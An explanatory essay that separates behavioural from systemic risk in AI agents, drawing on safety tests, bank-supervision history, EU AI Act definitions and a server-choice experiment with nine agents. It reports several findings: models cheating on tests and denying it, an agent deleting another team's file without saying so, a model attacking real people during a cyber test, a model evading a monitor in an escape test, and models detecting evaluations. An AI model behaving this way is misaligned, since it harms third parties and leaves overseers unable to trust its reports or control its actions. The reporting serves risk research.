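# Behavioural and Systemic Risk from Advanced AI Systems

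## Background: models, agents and how their behaviour is tested

Harm from advanced AI can come from the behaviour of a single system (behavioural risk) or from the way many systems act on, copy or depend on one another (systemic risk, a term with competing definitions). Interactions between systems can cause harm even when each system has passed its own safety tests, just as a banking crisis can bring down banks that each looked sound to inspectors. Most AI safety work has dealt with single systems. This section introduces the terms and explains the safety tests needed to understand why that may not be enough.

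### Models, agents and groups

A model is a trained AI program that turns inputs into outputs. The best known are large language models, which take in text and produce text. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a study from the scientific committee of the EU's financial stability watchdog, describes them as very large statistical models. Their developers estimate billions of parameters from trillions of pieces of data, and each output is essentially a guess. The same question can get different answers at different times.

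A model on its own only responds to prompts. An agent is a model with a task, tools and permission to act over several steps. For example, a bicycle manufacturer might use an agent to buy parts. The agent reads the stock list, works out that brake cables will run short in three weeks, emails four suppliers for quotes, negotiates and places an order. It may spend up to €20,000 on an order without approval. Its tools are the stock list, an email account and the ordering system. Without them, the same model could still draft a good letter to a supplier, but it could not place an order.

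The suppliers also have agents, which answer the letters and set the prices. The five agents form a group, though nobody designed it as one. They belong to different owners with different goals, and each responds to what the others write. Two of the suppliers may even have built their agents on the same model with different instructions. This is fairly likely because copying software costs little. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of running copies.

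### Disposition and conduct

A model's disposition is how likely it is to give each possible response in each situation it could encounter. Training sets these probabilities, and only a change to the model alters them. Conduct is what people observe an agent doing in the situations it actually encounters, which are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

Suppose the purchasing agent compares quotes and takes the cheapest when it holds several open ones, but accepts at once when a quote expires within the hour. For a year, all four suppliers leave their quotes open for a week, and the agent's record is faultless. Then one supplier's agent starts attaching one-hour deadlines, and the bicycle firm starts overpaying for cables, even though the model hasn't changed. The firm can also fix the problem without changing the model, by setting the ordering system to refuse any order until three quotes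 are on file. But the model is still disposed to accept expiring quotes at once, and it will do so again wherever that rule is missing.

Instructions are part of a model's surroundings too, and a small change in them can greatly affect its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence at the top of the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same sentence, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. How much a model's behaviour changes with its surroundings is therefore part of its disposition. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison rests on one environment.

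### Testing before release

Before a developer releases a model, its staff try to learn the model's disposition by sampling its behaviour. They invent situations, run the model many times in each, often with simulated tools and people, and score the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It also covers cheating and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the literal wording of a task but not its purpose. Outside testers also take part, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

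Such tests can identify specific weaknesses. In the safety documentation for its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model is somewhat more likely than the company's Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot check. This would matter to anyone using the model as a purchasing agent, since a supplier's agent might write that the finance director has already approved the price.

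This work usually assesses one model at a time. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation" although they would soon interact, and the Google and Anthropic assessments of 2026 each cover one named model. The reason is practical, because a developer controls its own model but cannot choose the other parties it will deal with. The company behind the bicycle firm's agent could stage ten thousand mock negotiations, but the real suppliers' agents come from other companies, follow instructions their owners keep private, and may change next month.

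A test can show that a model is disposed to cheat, at least in situations of that kind, but a test in which the model doesn't cheat reveals little about situations that weren't tried. Even for a single situation, zero bad runs out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence), which would mean about ten thousand failures for an agent that handles a million such cases. Simulated test environments add further uncertainty. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run an influence campaign. The score fell in a range that the company associates with a higher tier of risk, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test's targets were simulated rather than human.

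### Models that suspect a test

Sampling a model's behaviour works best when the model cannot tell that it is being tested. Current models often can tell, or at least consider the possibility. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December 2026, examines how well overseers can still follow what frontier models do. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the question of whether it was being evaluated in its reasoning, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a group called Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

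The 96% figure covers models raising the question of whether they are being tested, not necessarily concluding that they are or acting on that conclusion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that an earlier model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter count, of transcripts in which the model's internal states tied its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Anthropic models. Only these last four figures can be compared directly, and they suggest a rise.

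cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. In peralice's trial, Fable 5.2 behaved better when it suspected a test. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than when facing comparable decisions in real use. These decisions arose in long tasks where something, such as a warning or a restriction, should make the agent stop and think. Telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This suggests that a model may fail a test because it misreads the purpose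 and tries to pass a different one. peralice's sentence fits this explanation, since it announced a benchmark and also identified behaviour as what was being measured.

So one cannot simply discount good test results and take bad ones at face value. But it would be rash to excuse bad conduct just because the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software supplied to them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad conduct in a test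 as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test is a simulation.

As well as testing agents, developers monitor them after release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. This monitoring is becoming less reliable too. AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, try to escape from a weakly protected mock enclosure while a monitor checked its actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网.

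### Correlation

Suppose testers have correctly measured that a purchasing agent has a 1% chance each day of making a wild order, such as one for ten times the steel its owner needs. If ten bicycle makers use agents with that failure rate, what should a steel mill that supplies them expect?

The agents place one wild order every ten days on average, whether or not their errors are linked. The mill can absorb a single wild order, but ten on the same day would empty its warehouse, so it most needs to know how likely the orders are to coincide. If the agents err independently, the chance of at least one wild order on a given day is just under 10%, and the chance of all ten on the same day is negligible. If the agents always err together, because they share a model and the same odd price notice triggers the error in every copy, all ten firms place wild orders on about one day in 100 and none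 do on the other days.

Correlation is the degree to which things vary together. For two agents that each fail with probability *p*, and whose failures have correlation *ρ* (0 for independent failures, 1 for failures that always coincide), the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1%, that gives 1 in 10,000 when *ρ* is 0, about 1 in 200 when *ρ* is 0.5, and 1 in 100 when *ρ* is 1. A test of one model estimates *p* but not *ρ*. Estimating *ρ* requires comparing how several agents perform on the same inputs.

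All of this can happen without contact between the agents. Cecchetti and colleagues note that financial firms can have common exposures "with and without interconnectedness". Two banks may fail together because one owes the other money, or because both hold the same bad mortgages, even if they have never dealt with each other.

### Supervising banks and supervising banking

Bank supervisors met the problem first. For a long time they mainly checked each bank separately. In September 2000 Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' own bank, told a conference of supervisors that this was not enough. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) set out two aims. Microprudential supervision tries to keep individual institutions from failing, chiefly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential supervision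 tries to limit the economy's losses when large parts of the financial system get into trouble together. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential supervisor looks at the whole portfolio's performance and so worries about correlated failures, while a microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal attention.

The two aims rest on different views of how trouble starts. The microprudential view treats the state of the economy as an outside influence on each bank, whereas the macroprudential view treats it as a product of the banks' collective behaviour. A single bank is sensible to tighten lending in a recession, but if all banks do so, business suffers, more borrowers default, and even the careful banks' loans go bad. Crockett criticised the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". This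 standard may be stricter than necessary, since the occasional failure of one bank does no great harm and encourages the others to be careful. It may also be insufficient, since supervisors who ignore what banks do collectively can miss the danger. Crockett also insisted that the two approaches differ in their aims and theory, and much less in their instruments. Supervisors' tools necessarily act on individual banks, but they can serve the wider aim, for instance by applying a stricter standard to the banks whose collapse would cost the most.

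The financial system as a whole proved hard to measure. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) criticised the indicators available at the time for adding up data on single institutions without showing how risks were spread or how market participants affected one another. A league table of safety scores for fifty AI models would have the same gap. Two years later, Crockett's successor, Knight (2006), reported in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* that the wider view was gaining ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles.

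The 2008 crisis, unlike the earlier speeches, led the G20 governments to endorse the macroprudential approach in 2009, and central banks increasingly received mandates to apply it. The BIS economist Claudio Borio separated the question of how risk in the whole system builds up over time from the question of how it is distributed across institutions at any one moment. Regulators now have instruments for both, such as capital buffers that banks build up in good years and surcharges for the banks most important to the financial system.

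Cecchetti and colleagues have since applied the approach to AI. They think the existing instruments will probably be adequate if recalibrated, but they identify one danger that traditional stress tests capture poorly. If many banks rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it could make them fail simultaneously. Traditional tests rely on tables of what banks owe each other, which would not show this connection between two banks with no debts to each other.

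## Two kinds of risk and the rival meanings of "systemic"

A flaw in an AI model that many banks share is both a defect in one program and a threat to the banking system. Whether it counts as a "systemic risk" depends on the definition, because economists, AI researchers and EU lawmakers use the term for different harms. Behavioural risk is simpler to define.

### Behavioural risk

Behavioural risk is the risk of harm that traces to the disposition of an individual model. Suppose an agent meets situation *s* in a share *w*(*s*) of its tasks, the model acts badly there with probability *p*(*s*), and the damage when it does so is *h*(*s*). The expected harm per task is then

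Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*) *h*(*s*),

added up over all the situations the agent meets. The probabilities *p* are the model's disposition. The people who deploy the agent have more control over the other two terms, since they choose its tasks, tools and spending limits. Roughly, a harm traces to the disposition if a better model in the same job would not have caused it, though hard cases need a finer test.

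Behavioural risk can be very large. A thousand copies of a bad purchasing agent, working for a thousand unconnected firms, can be expected to do a thousand times the damage of one. But these harms add up, so anyone who knew the expected damage from one agent could calculate the expected total.

The definition also covers misuse. When someone asks a model for help making a poison and gets it, that person is to blame. But the model's ability and willingness to help are part of its disposition, and its developer can try to change either.

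Testers often measure reward hacking, a kind of bad conduct in which an agent cheats by satisfying whatever scores its work without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing firm Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a store of software files shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

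The two Google models scored far apart, so a model's maker is a poor guide to its behaviour. Small differences in the ranking mean little because the scores are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it had a 4% chance of cheating in each. The difference would matter a lot to a firm whose work resembled that one scenario. In terms of the formula, Gray Swan gives each scenario equal weight, while every real job has its own *w*.

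Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Forbidding specific tricks and threatening automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The study's 1,518 runs included only one for each combination of model, exercise and instructions, so the average across models is more reliable than any single model's result.

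Other tests have found bad conduct in leading models. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked targets without permission more often than two of its predecessors. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so they were measuring what the model would attempt.

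All these figures come from testing models one at a time, and they may not hold when models work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate do so.

### Failure that spreads through a system

The oldest of the rival meanings of "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces its history. Researchers formalised the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and it entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. Kaufman and Scott gave one of the most cited definitions, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its parts. Schwarcz later described systemic risk in terms of an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The European Systemic Risk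 Board, whose scientific committee produced the study by Cecchetti and colleagues, was set up by an EU regulation that refers to disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the wider economy.

These definitions do not quite agree. When banks fail together because they all hold the same bad mortgages, the failure is systemic by Kaufman and Scott's definition, since the system has broken down. It fits Schwarcz's description poorly, because no loss passed from one bank to the next. The EU regulation does not specify how the disruption arises. A flawed AI model shared by many banks is hard to classify for the same reason.

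Researchers who study complex systems have applied the idea of systemic risk beyond finance. They argue that when a system's parts depend closely on one another, a small disturbance can grow into a failure of the whole system that nobody could have predicted by inspecting the parts separately.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the same disturbance can also have very different effects in different systems. A coordinated computer virus could black out a power grid almost at once, while a gas network hit by the same virus would still have gas in its pipes. To judge how fragile a group of AI agents is, one therefore has to know what passes along the connections and how long each part can manage without the others, as well as how many connections there are.

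### Harm on the scale of a society

Many writers on AI call a risk systemic because of its size, however it arises. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, use the term for large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies. They acknowledge that finance uses it differently, but follow the EU's AI Act because they expect its definitions to set a global precedent. Starting from 1,781 documents, they selected 86 papers and drew from them 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk:

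- control
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance
- harms to non-humans
- information
- irreversible change
- power
- security
- warfare

The list is very broad. "Control" includes a single misaligned model acting against human interests, and "environment" includes pollution. "Harms to non-humans" covers both large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI that can suffer. Financial instability, the original systemic risk, is only one item under "economy".

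Some of this breadth comes from the search terms, which included "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", so a paper could enter the review without using the word "systemic". Uuk and colleagues also did not judge how plausible any of the risks are. The 13 categories are therefore best read as a catalogue of the large harms that academics associate with AI, and are weak evidence that those harms share a mechanism.

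Darius and colleagues study risks that emerge when AI agents interact, but they call such a risk systemic only if it could seriously damage a large part of a system or the values, assets or goods of a society. If a group of agents merely works inefficiently or fails at its own task, they call that a technical risk. On their definition, five purchasing agents that drive up the price of brake cables would pose no systemic risk, but agents that drive up prices across a national electricity market could.

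### The AI Act's legal sense

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models, such as large language models, that can perform a wide range of tasks. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

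According to Recital 111 in the preamble to the EU AI Act, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In finance, economists look for systemic risk in the links between institutions, whereas European AI regulators start with the power of a single model. The legal definition also includes the spread of risk, but the spread works differently. A model's flaw spreads down the value chain because other companies put copies of the model into their products, and those products need not affect one another.

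Recital 110 lists examples of systemic risk, including an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. It also mentions the effects of interaction and tool use. But under Article 3(65), such a risk would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice makes the emphasis on single models clearer. It advises developers on how to comply with the Act, and those who sign and follow it are presumed to comply. Hacker and colleagues report that it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

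All four risks mostly concern what one model can do. One model might give a would-be poisoner decisive help in a single conversation, and one agent can break into a computer network. Manipulation may take many conversations, but one model can carry them out, as can copies that need not communicate with each other. Loss of control is the least clear case, since agents could evade their overseers as a group, but one capable model might be enough. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon covers the same four subjects in an assessment of one model.

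Much of what EU law calls systemic risk is therefore behavioural risk. The Code also requires developers to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a developer could include failures among interacting agents. However, the main duties that follow from the classification fall on the developers of individual models.

### The critique and its four levels

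Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition contradicts decades of research on systemic risk in fields such as finance, which has focused more on interactions than on the properties of single components. They also examine the word "specific". If it referred to whole categories of risk found only in the most advanced models, it would exclude many risks, since older models can also assist a cyberattack. If it covered any risk from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, it could include everything from invented facts to biased hiring. They conclude that the law must mean a difference of degree, so that a risk qualifies when it is significantly greater in the most advanced models.

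One odd result of this is that even a grave danger does not count if it is equally grave in old and new models. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, which does not require a leading model. A model can also lose its status when rivals overtake it, even though it still does the same work for the same customers.

They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to impose duties only on the largest developers, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement. They propose that the Act define systemic risk separately from specifying which developers must deal with it. That would be an improvement, because the Act currently presents a decision about whom to regulate as a theory of where the danger comes from.

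They prefer the approach of an earlier EU law, the Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however sophisticated their technology is. It also lists the harms to assess, including the spread of illegal content and damage to elections. But it does not define systemic risk in general terms, and critics complain that this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

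Hacker and colleagues' own framework has four levels:

- **Single-model:** many institutions rely on one model or platform, so a single flaw disrupts them all.
- **Multi-model:** different models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.
- **Model and platform:** an AI system inside a large platform creates feedback loops or spreads harm. Their example is Grok, a model that produced sexual images of people without consent on the social network X.
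- **Model and institution:** AI becomes part of policing, finance or government and creates lasting weaknesses. A policing program that learns from biased records may keep sending officers to the same districts.

The label "single-model" is misleading, because the danger comes from how many institutions depend on the model. The same model with one customer would pose only a behavioural risk. In the policing example, one program in one police force could cause the harm without a second AI system. Hacker and colleagues include this example because they also consider the scale of a harm, whether it is collective and whether anyone can reverse it. Those are good reasons to take a harm seriously, but they are little help in deciding whether to change the model or its connections.

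### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the common division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on a faulty machine or a guilty person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, structure, which considers how a technology changes the circumstances in which people and governments make decisions.

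They give the example of Europe's railways, which some historians argue made the First World War more likely because the speed of mobilisation put pressure on each government to move before its rivals. The claim is disputed, but if it is right, railways contributed to the war without any train malfunctioning or being misused. AI might have a similar effect if it made hidden nuclear forces easier to find. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would have more reason to use them early in a crisis, even if every AI system involved worked perfectly.

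Social conditions also affect the technology. A company under pressure from competitors may release a system before it is ready. If this leads to an accident that looks technical, its causes are still partly economic.

Structural risk concerns how AI changes the incentives and options of people and institutions. It can come from one AI system, such as a submarine-tracking program that might unsettle a nuclear balance. Systemic risk, in the sense adopted below, requires several deployed AI systems that interact or depend on something in common. Suppose ten bicycle makers skimp on testing their purchasing agents because each fears falling behind. This competitive pressure is a structural problem, and it helps cause a systemic one if the ten agents then empty a steel mill's warehouse on the same morning. The two problems have different remedies. Common testing standards would ease the pressure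 to skimp, and the mill could protect its stock by limiting how much it sells in a day.

### Failures among several agents

Hammond and colleagues give the most detailed classification of what can go wrong between agents. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, including the general problem of alignment. They distinguish three failure modes based on the agents' objectives and whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

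Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. For example, two agents at the bicycle firm might each see that the brake cables are running low and each order a full supply. Agents share a goal only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents competing for the same prize don't share one.

Conflict has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers any case in which agents with partly different goals end up with one outcome when another was possible that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Wars, lawsuits and the overuse of a fishery can all fit this description.

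Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as suppliers' agents keeping prices high in a market where they should compete. Judging it requires a perspective from outside the group, because the result may meet the agents' goals and please their owners.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, however, because more capable agents can pursue their owners' interests more effectively, including at other people's expense.

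They also name seven risk factors that can produce these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others do not.
- **Network effects:** the pattern of connections allows errors to spread, or similar agents fail alike.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours agents with undesirable traits.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops.
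- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make promises that others can rely on.
- **Emergent agency:** a group develops goals or abilities that no member has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

The same factor can lead to different failures. For example, private information can cause a team to miscoordinate, or turn a negotiation between rivals into a conflict. The paper cautions that the factors may overlap and that its list may be incomplete.

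### The definition adopted here

From here on, "systemic risk" means the risk of harm that arises from several deployed systems interacting or depending on shared components. "Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense" refers to the definition in Article 3(65).

Interaction matters when one agent's conduct changes the situations another faces, as when a supplier's agent starts setting one-hour deadlines. Shared parts matter when they make systems fail together and the joint failure does more damage than the same failures would separately, as when ten wild orders reach the steel mill on one day. In both cases, adding up the expected harm of each agent measured alone gives the wrong total.

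The table applies the four meanings to some simple cases.

| Case | Finance | Harm to a whole society | AI Act | Interaction or common parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model gives a novice decisive help with a biological weapon | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many banks rely on the same flawed older model, fail together and bring down others | Yes | Yes | No, unless the risk is greater in the most advanced models | Yes |
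| Five purchasing agents drive up the price of brake cables in one town | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI puts much of the workforce out of work | No | Yes | Arguable | No, unless interaction among AI systems is the cause |

Under the adopted definition, a systemic risk can be small. This helps research because experimenters can study how harm spreads among five agents without endangering a country. But calling a risk systemic does not establish that it is serious. The definition excludes some of the gravest dangers, including a single model that helps to cause an epidemic. It also excludes structural risks unless they work through connected AI systems.

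It also excludes some events that economists would call systemic. Suppose one chatbot spreads a false rumour about a bank, the bank's customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the panic reaches other banks. The financial crisis is systemic, but the AI risk was behavioural, because only one AI system was involved and a more truthful model would not have started the rumour.

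## How to tell which kind of risk a harm belongs to

What-if questions like the one about the bank rumour can settle harder cases too, provided it is clear what changes and what stays fixed.

### Harm as a function of models and architecture

Let *H*(*d*, *a*) be the expected harm from a set of deployed systems, where *d* lists their models' dispositions and *a* is the architecture: who receives whose output, in what order, and with which permissions, limits, roles and incentives. Everything else, such as the tasks and the demand for steel, stays the same.

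Agents can change the situations that others meet and the damage that others' mistakes do, so the group's total can differ from the sum of what its members would do separately. The gap is

*E* = *H*(*d*, *a*) − (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ),

where *H*₁ is the harm that the first agent would cause if it worked alone, and so on. If *E* is zero, the harm is entirely behavioural, however large it is. A positive *E* is the systemic part. *E* can also be negative, for example when agents catch one another's mistakes.

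Hardly anyone could measure all this for a real market. But the notation suggests three tests that are easier to apply, at least roughly:

1. Would the harm occur if the agent acted alone? This compares *H*(*d*, *a*) with the separate terms *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on.
2. Does the harm vanish when someone replaces the model? This compares *H*(*d*, *a*) with *H*(*d*′, *a*).
3. Does the harm vanish when someone rearranges the same models? This compares *H*(*d*, *a*) with *H*(*d*, *a*′).

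The first test is the most useful for classifying a harm, because it shows whether the total harm is just the sum of the individual harms. The other two tests show what would reduce the harm.

Each test can give a wrong result if too much changes at once. An agent tested alone needs the same task, tools and instructions that it had in the group. In Vaid's study of cheating, agents in teams cheated far more often than single agents, even before they had seen any teammate's work. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

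The third test needs a similar restriction. An agent's permissions are part of the architecture, so unplugging an agent counts as changing the architecture, and it removes any harm the agent does. To find out whether a harm is systemic, one has to keep each agent's tools and powers fixed and change only its relations with other agents.

### Nine agents and two servers

The cleanest way to show that a harm is systemic is to keep the models and their prompts the same and change only which agents are grouped together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) did this with simulated computer servers.

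Each agent had one job, which it had to get processed at server A or server B before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report ran late and still listed it as unavailable. The researchers scripted the opening rounds so that every group reached the last round in the same position. Nine jobs were left, A had room for six and B for two, and all nine agents saw a record showing that A had just processed a request. Each agent then chose A, B or waiting, without seeing what the others chose. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

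*C*(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Sending seven requests to A and two to B completes eight jobs, the most possible. Sending all nine to A completes only six and leaves B idle. The harm is the number of jobs by which a group falls short of eight.

A lone agent that chose A would get its job done. But in groups, four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A, and the fifth sent too many to B.

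The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, while in the other each agent in a group saw a different one. Each condition had 24 groups and used the same 24 numbers, with each number appearing in nine prompts. The two conditions therefore used the same 216 prompts, distributed differently among the groups.

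| Model | Numbers within a group | Requests to A (of 216) | Groups completing all eight jobs (of 24) | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Same | 160 | 0 | 5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Different | 158 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Same | 142 | 1 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Different | 144 | 13 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Same | 216 | 0 | 6.00 |
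| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Different | 216 | 0 | 6.00 |

For Sol, the share of requests going to A barely changed, but the average shortfall fell from 2.88 jobs to 0.75. Someone who checked the 216 decisions one by one would have found the same behaviour in both conditions. In the earlier formula for joint failures, the probability *p* stayed the same and the correlation *ρ* changed.

Sol seems to have applied a threshold to the number. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. When a whole group saw the same high number, most of the group could go to B together. This happened in seven of the 24 groups, and those seven completed only two to four jobs each. When the numbers differed, a few agents in most groups had high ones, and those agents used B.

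Haiku always chose A regardless of the numbers, so regrouping the prompts made no difference. But when the instructions explicitly assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, Haiku followed them, and its groups completed 7.46 jobs on average. So if one rearrangement fails to remove a harm, another may still succeed.

The loss in this experiment was a minor inefficiency, since only a few simulated jobs missed a deadline. It also depended on the agents having too few rounds for the jobs left. When only six jobs were left, or when the agents had one more round, Haiku's groups lost nothing even though every agent still chose A.

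The experiment covered two servers and one kind of recovery, and the agents could not communicate with one another. Ezaki and colleagues also found that a model's answers to identical prompts varied between sessions days apart. This variation is a problem for any test that assumes *d* is fixed, so it is better to run both arrangements at the same time.

### Would a better agent have avoided it?

A sceptic could reply that the nine agents reasoned poorly. An agent that considered the other eight would expect many of them to choose A. If all eight do, a ninth request to A succeeds with probability 6/9, while a request to B is certain to succeed. On this view, any group harm can be described as bad individual behaviour because a better agent would have foreseen it, so better models would eliminate systemic risk.

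The trouble is that all nine agents can reason this way. If they do, and all go to B, they complete two jobs instead of six. Agents that receive identical inputs and cannot communicate have no basis for dividing the work between them. The best they can do is to randomise, each choosing A with the same probability *p*. The expected number of completed jobs is then

E[min(*M*, 6) + min(9 − *M*, 2)],

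where *M*, the number of agents that choose A, follows a binomial distribution with nine trials. This peaks at 7.40 jobs when *p* is about 0.74. Even at that ideal probability, luck decides how many agents go where, and a group completes all eight jobs only about 54% of the time.

The sceptic is right about most of the loss in this example, but not all of it. When everyone chooses A and two jobs are lost, better dispositions could recover up to 1.40 of them on average. No disposition could recover the remaining 0.60 while the agents' inputs stay identical, but assigning seven agents to A and two to B would recover both jobs.

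Even the 1.40 would require agents that care about the group's total. Agents that knew the capacities and the number of competitors, but each cared only about its own job, would settle on choosing A with probability 0.81, according to Ezaki and colleagues, and would complete 7.29 jobs. Each agent's choice would be sensible given what the others do, but the group would still fall 0.71 jobs short.

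Real models did worse than this, and prompting them to think about their competitors did not reliably help. When the researchers told Haiku's agents that nine of them were still active, they all kept choosing A. The same information made an OpenAI model called Luna crowd into A more under one layout of the status report and less under another, with no effect on average. In a similar earlier experiment on traffic, the team warned every agent that other drivers might follow the same advice. The agents all reacted to the warning in much the same way, so the congestion persisted.

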